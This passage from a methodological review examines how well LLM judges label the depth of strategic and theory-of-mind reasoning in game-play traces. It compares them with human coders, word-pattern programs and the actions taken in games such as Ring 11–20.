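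In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) give an idea of how much the excluded messages might matter. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric. Thirteen models and the three researchers each labelled 100 texts per classification. To measure the effect of contested texts, the researchers set aside one person's labels and split the texts by whether the other two people agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the third person on about 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent of the texts where they did not.

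A study that scored only the uncontested texts would report 89 percent agreement. If a fifth of the texts were contested, overall agreement would be about 84 percent. The drop could be larger or smaller for level-k labels, which have four or six possible values instead of two.

The scores also include agreement by chance. A rough correction for the jury messages assumes that GPT 5.4 used each label as often as the annotators did. About half of the messages were at level 0 or level 2, and chance agreement is between 0.37 and 0.49, depending on how that half divides between the two levels. An accuracy of 0.84 then corresponds to a Cohen's kappa between 0.69 and 0.75. Researchers would call that substantial agreement, but it applies only to the messages on which the annotators agreed.

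Accuracy, like basic kappa, counts all errors equally, and the article does not break errors down by level. Çelebi and Penczynski reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses a label or assigns it wrongly. But they weighted each level by how common it is, so the rare level-3 messages still have little effect on the score.

The direction of the errors also affects the average level. If every error on the jury messages were one level too high, GPT 5.4 would overstate the average by 0.16. If half were one level too high and half one level too low, the average would be right. A researcher who uses the judge to compare two groups whose averages differ by a tenth of a level needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and whether the errors are the same in both groups.

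Çelebi and Penczynski call writing from economics experiments a best case for LLM judges, because the players use a narrow vocabulary, the codebooks are based on a formal theory, and the researcher can describe the whole game in the prompt. A reasoning trace from a model that plays the same game shares some of these advantages. But people wrote all 1,344 messages in the study, and a judge that labels short messages well may fail to find, in a long trace, the argument that decided the model's choice.

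### A judge that followed the decision

Agreement was much lower in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a judge on reasoning written by models. However, this judge checked whether the reasoning was consistent with the model's actions and assigned character, and did not label its depth.

The models played an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the proposer could try again, for up to five rounds in all. The researchers told each model to be greedy, fair or selfless. Before acting, each model wrote about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, served as the judge. For each of 162 samples, GPT-4o and three of the researchers answered yes or no to whether the reasoning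 fit the decision and whether it fit the assigned character.

Overall, the judge's answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human ones. The correlation was highest (0.52) on whether a proposer's reasoning fitted its offer. It was close to zero (0.03) on whether a responder's reasoning fitted its character.

Yadav and colleagues then read the 88 answers on which the judge disagreed with the human majority. Seventy of these disagreements concerned the assigned character. The judge had often approved the reasoning because the final decision was acceptable, a pattern they call outcome bias. For example, a responder told to be selfless justified accepting an offer by citing the proposer's fair intentions and never mentioned its own wish to give. The human readers marked this as inconsistent with its character. The judge frequently marked such reasoning as consistent because accepting did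 not break any rule.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it showed the judge the decision and asked both questions together, although only the first requires the decision. Wang and colleagues (for the minimum level) and Zhang and Sarkar avoided this problem by hiding the decision. If a depth judge sees that a player asked for 17 shekels in the 11–20 game, it could read three steps into a trace that states only one. Its labels would then agree with the decisions partly because it had inferred the labels from them.

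The evidence for outcome bias is still indirect, because Yadav and colleagues inferred it from reading the disagreements and did not rerun the judge with the decision removed. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because its prompt explained consistency with a character in a single sentence, while the human readers received a briefing and detailed guidelines. Given how much definitions helped in the level-k study, a fuller prompt might have raised the correlation.

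Disagreement among the three human readers was also part of the problem, because it limited how closely any judge could agree with all of them. The researchers measured the readers' agreement with one another using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less affected when one answer dominates. AC1 was about 0.76 on whether the reasoning fitted the action, but only 0.26 for proposers and 0.38 for responders on whether it fitted the character.

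Agreement was worst on traces in which the model wrote only about the other player's mind. The human AC1 for fit with character was 0.70 when responders had written about their own beliefs, but −0.19, worse than chance, when they had written about the proposer's. This is partly because a trace about someone else's wishes gives little evidence of the writer's own character. A codebook could specify how to label such traces, but without a rule, coders have to invent their own. These are also the traces where it matters most that a depth judge labels correctly.

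The same contrast between visible actions and inferred states appears in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which compares how people and models applied 72 codes to messages about education. Overlap between the human and model labels for each code was measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.63 for "Grading", which can usually be identified from concrete words, and 0.03 for "Professional Development Needs". It was below 0.2 for about 35 codes that required the reader to infer an intention or recognise a teaching pattern.

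Some depth labels can be read almost directly from the text, while others require inference. "They will say 33, so I say 22" all but states the level. To label a jury message, a judge has to work out whether the writer expects the other teams to follow the colours they saw, which the writer may only hint at.

Some of GPT-4o's weaknesses may be specific to that model rather than common to LLM judges. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, GPT-4o left 40.7 percent of the messages uncoded, compared with 2.2 percent for the human coders, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus assigned codes about as often as people did. The ultimatum study and the level-k study also differ in the judge, the instructions, the question and the kind of text, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

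### Agreement among people as the standard

Baranski and colleagues suggest that a model's labels should differ from a person's no more than two people's labels differ from each other. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) made such a comparison using chat messages from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Coders named the strategy that a message announced, such as answering each defection with one of their own or punishing a single defection forever.

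The two human coders, who were the researchers themselves, agreed on 83.2 percent of 286 samples (kappa 0.62). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 received their codebook word for word and matched the final human labels 85.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.64). This comparison slightly favours the model, because its labels were checked against those the coders had agreed on after resolving their disagreements, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt.

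High agreement on these labels does not require much understanding of strategy, either. Anwar and Georgalos also wrote a 357-line program that looks for set phrases and sentence patterns. It reached a kappa of 0.76 with the final human labels, compared with 0.60 between the two human coders on a partly different sample.

The category closest to reasoning about other minds, "belief prediction", was very rare. The two coders agreed on 98.5 percent of the samples, but almost always because both marked the category absent. Their kappa was −0.007, and the program did no better. Anwar and Georgalos therefore decline to interpret the category. Very deep reasoning could raise the same problem if it is rare in a set of traces, since a researcher cannot tell from two examples of level 4 whether a judge recognises it.

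Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of agreement on a larger scale. The figures are averages of Krippendorff's alpha, and the range for models leaves out the oldest, Mistral 7B:

| Tasks | Among people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

They conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that agreement alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The newest model they compared was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

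The result depends on which people the models are compared with. The three coders had no training, practice round or discussion, because the researchers wanted them to know only what the models knew. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three coders much less than the models did, so a judge compared with such workers would have an even lower standard to meet. In the second row of the table, the models and the people are similarly unreliable, and a judge that met only that standard for reasoning depth would not be fit to compare two groups of traces.

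For one task, labeling whether officials discussed an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders, the standard for judging the models, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the coders, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

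When a judge and a human coder disagree, the judge may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the text may permit both labels. An accuracy score counts every disagreement as the judge's error. In the political science tasks, the models disagreed with each other far more on the texts that human coders had disagreed about, and Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of ambiguity. It could also be a sign of difficulty. A trace with five nested best responses may have one correct label that most readers, human or not, miss because they lose count. Collecting more labels will not distinguish ambiguity from difficulty, but checking the trace step by step against the codebook often will.

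Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when a text can reasonably be given two labels. If 40 of 100 traces are clearly at level 2 or above, 45 are clearly below, and 15 could be either, the share at level 2 or above is between 40 and 55 percent. The lower and upper bounds that economists record by hand give the same kind of range, which ran from 29 to 61 percent in the two-thirds beauty contest. A judge that returned one level per message would have reported a single figure, without showing how much of it depended on choices between defensible readings.

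## Depth labels compared without a human standard

Many studies have no human labels. Their researchers can still compare one automatic labeller with another, read a few traces informally, or test whether the labels change with the task. Each check catches some errors, but labels can pass all of them and still measure something other than depth.

### Three labellers and 141 notes

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) had language models play a party game in which villagers vote each day to expel a suspected werewolf. One extra player, the Jester, wins only if the others vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. A good Jester therefore has to look guilty to the villagers but ordinary to the werewolves, who know their teammates and ought to protect a Jester they recognise.

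After each game, the model that had played the Jester wrote short notes on what to do next time. GPT-4.1 wrote 42, DeepSeek-V3.1 52 and Llama-3.3-70B 47. Mittal sorted the notes into three orders of theory of mind. A first-order note is a plain instruction. A second-order note mentions how others see the Jester, such as advice "to appear erratic and untrustworthy". A third-order note contrasts two ways others might see the Jester, such as looking like a werewolf rather than someone on the villagers' side.

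A program assigned these orders by searching each note for set word patterns. As a check, Mittal gave the same definitions to two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which relabelled every note. The table gives the share of notes at the third order, with the counts that the percentages imply:

| Author of the notes | Program | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.4% (8 of 52) | 26.9% (14) | 38.5% (20) |
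| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% (2 of 42) | 9.5% (4) | 11.9% (5) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% (0 of 47) | 2.1% (1) | 0% (0) |

On individual notes, the judges agreed with the program no better than chance. Cohen's kappa was −0.005 for the DeepSeek judge and −0.054 for the Llama judge. Mittal's explanation is that the judges counted any phrase that showed awareness of an audience as at least second order, while the program required an explicit verb of perception, such as "appear" or "seem". To give an invented example, the judges would label "Keep everyone's attention on me" second order, and the program would label it first order.

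A consistent difference of this kind could push kappa to zero even if the judges and the program broadly agreed about which notes were deeper, because basic kappa treats a near miss as a full disagreement. Suppose that the program puts 60 notes at order 1, 30 at order 2 and 10 at order 3, and that a judge puts every note one order higher except the 10 already at the top of the scale. They agree only on those 10, and kappa is −0.15, although the judge has not reversed the order of any two notes.

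Nothing shows that this happened, though. A table of the program's labels against each judge's would show whether it did, but Mittal does not publish one. Mittal also does not report how often the two judges agreed with each other. If they agreed often, the program was probably the odd one out; otherwise, the definitions probably leave too much open.

### What a matching rank order shows

Mittal defends the conclusion by arguing that it depends on the ranking of the three models, which was the same for all three labellers. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first, GPT-4.1 second and Llama-3.3-70B last.

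There are six ways to rank three models, so a judge that labelled at random would match the program's ranking about one time in six. Two such judges would both match it about one time in 36, if they were independent of each other. Pure luck is therefore not the most likely explanation, although two language models working from the same definitions may well make the same mistakes. (Both judges had also written some of the notes, but neither put more of its own notes at the third order than the other judge did.)

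DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks well above Llama-3.3-70B whichever labeller is used, but the order of GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B is less certain. The program counted two notes for GPT-4.1 and none for Llama-3.3-70B. If those two had fallen at random among the 89 notes these models wrote, both would have been GPT-4.1's 22 percent of the time. The DeepSeek judge's count of four to one is only slightly stronger evidence, but the Llama judge's count of five to none is harder to attribute to chance.

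A bigger problem is that labellers can produce the same ranking without picking the same notes. Of the notes by DeepSeek-V3.1, the program put eight at the third order and the DeepSeek judge put 14 there, but the 14 could include all of the eight or none of them. Almost any feature common in one model's writing and rare in another's could produce the ranking. Mittal's program also sorted the notes into nine categories of strategy, and three of these rank the models in the same order as the depth labels. One of the three picks out notes with words such as "vote" and "consensus". It covers 44.2 percent of the notes by DeepSeek-V3.1, 9.5 percent of those by GPT-4.1 and 2.1 percent of those by Llama-3.3-70B. It would therefore pass the rank-order test, although counting mentions of voting does not measure theory of mind.

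The program is not a sound standard for the judges either, since Mittal reports no comparison of its labels with a human reader's. Its patterns are public, and they give order 3 to any note that contains "villager-aligned", a term Mittal lists among the most distinctive in the notes by DeepSeek-V3.1. The invented note "Say you are not the Jester" also gets order 3, because "not the Jester" matches a pattern. "Look guilty to the villagers but ordinary to the wolves" describes the Jester's ideal strategy, but it matches no pattern and gets order 1.

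Mittal prints seven sample notes with their orders, but the published patterns give a different order for four of them. One note, by Llama-3.3-70B, recommends using the other players' "reactions" to adjust strategy. It is labeled first order, although "reaction" is one of the second-order patterns. The labels may come from another version of the patterns, or some of the samples may be wrong.

It is also doubtful that the scale counts nested mental states, which theory-of-mind order should measure. The thought "they will take me for a werewolf and not for a villager" attributes one belief to the other players. Adding "and not for a villager" makes that belief more specific but adds no further layer of nesting. A judge could therefore apply Mittal's definition perfectly without measuring recursion depth.

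Mittal uses the depth ranking to explain why some models gained more than others from their notes. With notes, the Jester's share of wins rose from 30 to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40 to 60 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, but fell from 70 to 60 percent for GPT-4.1. The depth ranking instead places GPT-4.1 second and Llama-3.3-70B third. In a larger rerun that shuffled the roles between games, GPT-4.1 gained 31 percentage points, which would match its second place in the depth ranking, but Mittal did not rerun the other two models. The original figures come from only ten games per condition, too few to settle the order.

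The comparison supports the modest claim that DeepSeek-V3.1's notes contain more explicit talk about which side the Jester seems to be on than Llama-3.3-70B's notes do. It doesn't support any particular percentage or show which notes are deep. Two people could resolve much of this uncertainty by labeling the 141 notes, each a sentence or two long, in an afternoon.

### A judge that also wrote the test

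The word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues, published in July 2026, is called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is an answer that people can settle on without communicating, because it stands out to all of them. Each pair of players chooses from four words. For a tailor and a surgeon, these are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches", which suits both professions, and "bicycle", which suits neither. The best choice depends on who knows the other's profession:

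| Who knows | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It is the natural overlap |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon cannot aim for the tailor's trade, so the tailor has to go to the surgeon's |
| Neither player | bicycle | No word tied to a profession can serve as common ground |

The prompts also tell both players who knows what. Fourteen models each played 90 games against copies of themselves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the traces on a four-level scale:

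| Label | Name | What the trace reasons about |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Shallow | Only the words, or nothing in particular |
| 0 | Behavioural | What the other player will do |
| 1 | Other-directed | What the other player knows or thinks |
| 2 | Recursive | What the other player knows or thinks about the writer's own mind |

Level 2 includes all deeper reasoning, so the scale can separate recursive reasoning from the rest but cannot measure how far the recursion goes. A trace with four nested beliefs gets the same label as a trace with two.

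The human contribution was ten randomly drawn example traces, which the four researchers labelled together, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed. Five of the ten are at level 1 and only two are at level 2. All ten also went into the judge's prompt, so none can be used to test it. Rocca and colleagues report that their own reading of the output suggests the labels are "highly reliable", and they plan formal tests of agreement, either with people or among several models. Mittal's study shows that a test among models alone could leave open whether a model can reliably label reasoning depth.

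The judge's prompt gives some reason for doubt. One of its level-2 examples comes from a game in which only one player knows the other's profession. The label is based on the phrase "they know I am aware they are a pianist", but the informed player's instructions had already said of the pianist, "They know that you know who they are." The trace then uses this fact as a reason for choosing the pianist's word, but the explanation attached to the label does not mention that. A judge that learns from the example could therefore give the top level to any trace that repeats its instructions. The instructions for the other two conditions also contain nested knowledge. A simple control would be to have the judge label a trace that only paraphrases the player's instructions.

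Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge, also wrote the ten scenarios and was the best of the fourteen players. Writing the scenarios may have helped it play, because a model is likely to find the same links again, such as the ones it had offered between a botanist and a web developer ("root") and between a chef and a software engineer ("server"). As the judge, it rated only two models as keeping their reasoning about the partner consistent with the facts of the game, itself and Gemma 4 31B, which also comes from Google.

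Some evidence that doesn't come from the judge supports that verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all of its games when at least one player knew the other's profession, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the words. The finding that most models coordinate poorly when knowledge is unequal or absent doesn't depend on the depth labels. Rocca and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to models losing track of what their partner knows, but they base this explanation on a judge's labels for reasoning errors, and they report no formal test of those labels either. Zhang and Sarkar, who also used a single judge, warn that any mistakes it makes will affect their results.

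### A model that counts its own nested beliefs

In February 2025, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis went further in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* by using the subject model as its own judge. A hypergame describes a game in which each player can have a different view of the situation, including a view of the other player's view. The researchers asked how many of these nested views a model uses in a two-player beauty contest.

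The model first reads the rules and writes out its reasoning about what the opponent will choose, ending with the number it expects. It then analyses that text and estimates how many nested beliefs the text contains. The researchers use this estimate as their measure of depth and write it as κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa). The model picks its own number last, so it cannot base κ on that choice.

The researchers do not print the prompt for the counting step, and their definitions leave it unclear where the count begins. Under one definition, κ is the number of perspectives in the reasoning, starting with the player's own. But their example of κ = 2 is a player's belief about a second player's belief about a third player's reasoning, which involves three perspectives. Two careful readers of the paper could therefore assign counts that differ by one on every text.

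| Subject model | Mean number chosen | Level implied by the mean | Mean κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

GPT-4o ranks as the deepest reasoner by its numbers, but GPT-4o-mini ranks as the deepest by κ. The two Claude models have the same κ, although their numbers are more than half a level apart. All four models are from 2024.

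The levels are doubtful too, so κ is not necessarily the faulty measure. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who notices this can choose 0 without any belief about the opponent. The level formula also assumes that the best response to 50 is 33. But in a two-player game, a player's own number makes up half of the average, so the number that equals two thirds of the average against 50 is 25. If each step halves the number, GPT-4o's mean of 11.2 corresponds to about level 2.2 instead of 3.7. This is close to its κ, but the same correction puts Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 0.8, well below its κ.

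In a second experiment, the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to act either as first-year students or as professors of game theory. Mean κ was higher for professors than for students, at 2.5 versus 1.97 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 2.4 versus 1.8 with GPT-4o. The levels implied by their numbers were also higher. Trencsenyi and colleagues had expected this, and it is mild evidence that κ responds to something real. But κ may be responding to style, since a model that plays a professor is likely to write like one. The researchers also don't say whether the model was still in character when it did the counting. If it was, it rated the depth of its own reasoning while playing a professor.

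The researchers present κ as a complement to levels and accept that little can be inferred from it so far about the quality of the reasoning. κ currently records how many nested beliefs a model reports finding in its own text. A person could count the nested beliefs in a few dozen of the same texts to show how far the model's counts differ from the actual number.

### Labels that change with the task

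*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* had a better way to test a judge without human labels, because its prompts set the subject models' goals. It gave 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world, with three versions of the prompt. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second offered a reward for giving the same answer as another model, and the third offered a reward for giving a different answer.

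Gemini-2.5-Flash, the judge, then sorted each text into one of eight categories. Three form a scale of depth. "Primary salience" means choosing the first answer that comes to mind, "secondary salience" means choosing the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind, and "higher-order salience" means choosing what a player who uses secondary salience would choose. The other five cover focal points such as the Eiffel Tower, rare answers, attempts to avoid the rare answers that others will pick, random choice, and texts with no strategy. The prompt lists typical phrases for each category, and the phrases for two depths can differ by only a few words. For example, "obvious" is a sign of primary salience, while "obvious for others" is a sign of secondary salience.

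The judge was not told which model had written a text or which version of the prompt that model had received. This is a sensible precaution, but the version can often be inferred from the text, since a model trying to match another player will usually mention it. The plain version of the prompt doesn't refer to another player, so there was little reason for secondary salience to appear in responses to it.

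The labels changed in the expected direction, and by more than the answers did. When matching earned a reward, the categories for strategic reasoning gained 68 percentage points over the plain version, while agreement between copies of a model rose 14 points, from 58 to 72 percent. When differing earned the reward, the labels again moved by 68 points, and agreement fell 31 points, to 27 percent.

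The researchers take the labels as further evidence that the models reason strategically. The judge may instead be giving credit for restating the task. But the labels can differ from the answers without being wrong. A model that thinks of Paris first, and then reasons that another model will also think of Paris, has gone one step deeper without changing its answer. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

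One part of the study comes close to a test with known answers. The judge also labeled who the writer believed the other player to be. When the prompt said that the other player was using an identical copy of the model, the most common labels were "copy" and "not mentioned". When the prompt described the other player as a person, the most common were "human" and "not mentioned". The judge could evidently pick out a stated fact from a long text. Identifying the argument behind a choice is harder, and the prompts did not supply a correct label for that argument.

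The researchers also analysed the texts with a second method. They collected 227,907 sentences containing words such as "obvious", "rare" or "random", converted each into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning), and matched it to the closest of six reference meanings. Most of the sentences favoured common answers in the plain and matching versions and dealt with rare ones in the differing version, which fits the judge's labels. However, the six meanings cover only whether the writer wants or avoids a common, rare or random answer. They do not distinguish an answer that occurs to the writer from one the writer expects to occur to someone else, so this method cannot confirm the depth labels.

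## Checking stated depth against the action taken

When a subject model plays a game with known payoffs, researchers can check the labels against its action without relying on human coders. They can infer one level of reasoning from the action and another from the trace, then see whether the two match. This works only if the action reveals the level, and experiments with people show that it often doesn't.

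### What actions alone get wrong

Li and Rong (2023), in *A Two-Step Guessing Game*, designed a version of the beauty contest that detects whether a player's number came from best-response reasoning. They found that 81 percent of their subjects had not reasoned this way. With the usual method, which infers the level from the number, the figure would have been 12 percent. Every level above 0 requires a best response, so the usual method would have credited most of these people with reasoning they had not done. The number alone can mislead because someone who picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random has a 15 percent chance of landing within two of 33, 22 or 15, the choices for levels 1 to 3.

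Even when a number does come from reasoning, it doesn't show why the player stopped there. Jin (2021), in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, compared people's choices in games where everyone moves at once with their choices where players move in turn. Responding correctly when moving in turn took one more step of reasoning, so players already at the limit of their ability would fail. More than half of the players at levels 2 and 3 were at their limit. The rest could have reasoned further, and presumably stopped because they did not expect the others to. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*, note that several experiments attribute low levels to players' beliefs about others, but that the effect of these beliefs is hard to separate from that of limited ability.

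Levels also vary from game to game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found no correlation between people's levels in two families of games. An action that matches a trace can therefore support a label for that one play, but not a general claim about the player.

### Games that separate the levels

Zhang and Sarkar, whose August 2026 study is the most careful comparison of traces with actions so far, use the term level-k distinguishability for the requirement that each level lead to a different action. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player, a game separates the levels up to depth K when

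a⁽ʲ⁾ ≠ a⁽ᵏ⁾ for all 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

The bargaining game in which levels 0 and 2 make the same claim fails this test whatever the level-0 player claims. If there are q items and a level-0 player claims s of them, every even level claims s and every odd level claims q − s. The action can therefore show at most whether a player's level is odd or even.

The same problem is harder to see when researchers fit levels to choices statistically. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that does this for language models, caps the scale at level 4, partly because the fitted choices at levels 3 and 4 were almost identical for every model tested. *CHBench* concludes that four levels are enough to describe the models. But if two levels predict the same choices, the choices cannot show which level a model is using, so the cap may result more from the games than from the models.

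Zhang and Sarkar built one new game and modified three known ones so that each level has its own action:

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 to level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Choose 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bid earns 12, and a tie earns 6 each | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
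| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20. Both demands are met if they total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80 percent of itself and the other player gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, …, 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus bonuses that depend on their neighbours | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, 20 |

In the first three games, a model can find the level-10 action without ten steps of reasoning. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, it only has to notice that the first step lowers the number by 2, then subtract ten times that amount from 70. The Nash demand game breaks its pattern only at the last step, where undercutting 11 with a demand of 10 would earn 8, while settling for 9 earns 9. It is therefore impossible to tell from a correct answer in these games whether the model reasoned repeatedly about its opponent or continued a series.

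Ring 11–20 prevents this shortcut. A player earns a bonus of 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k−1 and so to choose the same number. The player then has three options worth comparing: 3 less than that number, 7 more (if this is no higher than 20), and 20, the largest amount available without a bonus.

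| Neighbours' level | Neighbours' choice | Earnings from 3 less | Earnings from 7 more | Earnings from 20 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 27 | – | 20 | 17 |
| 1 | 17 | 24 | – | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 | – | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 | – | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 22 | – | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 | 19 | 26 | – | 20 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 23 | – | 20 | 13 |
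| 9 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 20 |

The sequence falls by 3 until the neighbours choose 11. Going down to 8 would then earn only 18, even with the large bonus, so the best response jumps up to 18. A model that keeps subtracting 3 would continue with 8, 5 and 2. These numbers don't match any level, so the scoring program would count them as errors rather than assign them to another depth.

At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, the level-0 choice, so a model that submits 20 could have reasoned ten steps or none. Zhang and Sarkar therefore left out the 320 Ring trials in which 20 was the correct answer. The models had submitted 20 in 230 of them.

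### How the two depths are computed

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only copies values stated in the trace, with supporting quotations, and a program turns them into levels. If the trace doesn't contain a value, the judge must leave that field empty instead of guessing. The main fields are the level-0 action, the chain of numbers attributed to players at successive levels, the action the writer finally expects from the opponent, and the response the writer says is best.

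The stated depth is one more than the level of the expected action, and the enacted depth is the level of the submitted number. The program also checks whether each number in the written chain is a best response to the one before it.

Zhang and Sarkar illustrate the procedure with a constructed trace from the modified 11–20 game. The prompt gives the opponent's level as 5. The trace starts from 70 and lists 68, 66, 64, 62 and 60 for levels 1 to 5. It predicts that the opponent will choose 60 and gives 58 as the best response, which earns 58 + 24 = 82, compared with 67 for choosing 59 and 70 for choosing 70. The judge reports the chain and an expected opponent action of 60. The program identifies 60 as the level-5 action, so the stated depth is 6. The submitted number, 58, is the level-6 action, so the enacted depth is also 6. All five steps in the chain are best responses.

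Either depth can be missing. A trace may not include a prediction of what the opponent will do, or it may contain a number that belongs to no level, such as 61. The program then returns no depth for that trace.

### When the prompt gives the opponent's level

The four subject models, all older than the strongest models of December 2026, each played the four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. Correct play is one level above the opponent, so the target depth ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other three, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, which contained little, moderate or heavy random variation. Each model played every combination of game, opponent level and condition 20 times, for a total of 3,200 trials per model.

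When the prompt described the opponent, the stated and enacted depths were almost the same for nearly every model at every target depth. The models also usually chose the right action. The table gives the percentage of correct actions, with the percentage within one level of the target in parentheses:

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |
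| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |

The Ring results rule out simple subtraction as the models' main method. A model that always subtracted 3 would be right at three of the nine depths scored, or 33 percent, and allowing an error of one level would not raise its score. Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right 41.1 percent of the time but within one level 97.8 percent of the time, so it was following the jumps.

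Beyond level 4, Sonnet usually played one level below the target, and its traces were also one level short, though each step it wrote was normally a correct best response. In the worked example, this would mean expecting 62 and choosing 60. This looks more like a counting error than a limit on how deeply Sonnet can reason, because a model that had reached its limit should fall further behind as the target rises.

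The wording of the prompts may explain where the error starts. The prompts described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and then described what those opponents assume. From level 4 up, the prompts gave only the level's name and an explanation of how levels work. Sonnet's shortfall also begins at level 4. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth.

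The depths of Sonnet's trace and action still matched when both missed the target, so the depth extracted from the trace carried information about the action beyond what the prompt supplied. If both had always equalled the target, they might have matched only because each followed the level named in the prompt.

### How much the agreement proves

The comparison includes only trials in which both depths could be read. Zhang and Sarkar call the agreement an "upper estimate" because confused traces are harder to read and more likely to be wrong. For example, if 70 of 100 traces gave both depths and 67 of those matched, the agreement would be 96 percent. If half of the other 30 would have matched on a closer reading, the true figure would be 82 percent. Zhang and Sarkar don't report how many trials were excluded. They also present the agreement as a pair of curves for each model, without giving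 the share of individual traces in which the two depths match. The curves can coincide even when individual depths differ, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The judge was not fully blind, either. Zhang and Sarkar withheld the opponent's description, but a trace often repeats it, as the worked example does with "My opponent is Level 5". A judge that knows the rules could work out from this sentence that the opponent should choose 60, even if the trace settled on 62. The judge also didn't see the submitted action, but the example trace gives 58 as the best response, and the judge has a field for recording the best response. This stated choice could influence which earlier number the judge treats as the writer's expectation.

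Checking the quotations against the trace exposes invented values, but it cannot confirm that the judge picked the right phrase. The example contains six candidates for the opponent's action, and a judge that reported 62 could support it with a real quotation from the trace, which would make the stated depth 5 instead of 6. The judge can mark the final expectation as ambiguous and list the candidates, but deciding whether it is ambiguous also requires judgement.

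Selection errors of this kind would normally reduce the agreement. If the judge often picked the wrong number without regard to the action, the stated depth would drift away from the enacted depth. The close match is therefore reasonable evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 usually extracted the right number from these traces, provided that the stated choice did not guide it. It is not a substitute for a human benchmark, which the study lacks. A person reading a sample of traces could show how often the judge went wrong and whether it erred more with one subject model than another. With a single judge, there is also no second set of extractions to compare. (The judge comes from the same family as Sonnet 4.6, a separate problem.)

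The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 20 repetitions of each combination used the same prompt and any history of past actions it included, so they often succeeded or failed together. When Zhang and Sarkar accounted for this, the uncertainty around each model's results typically grew about fourfold.

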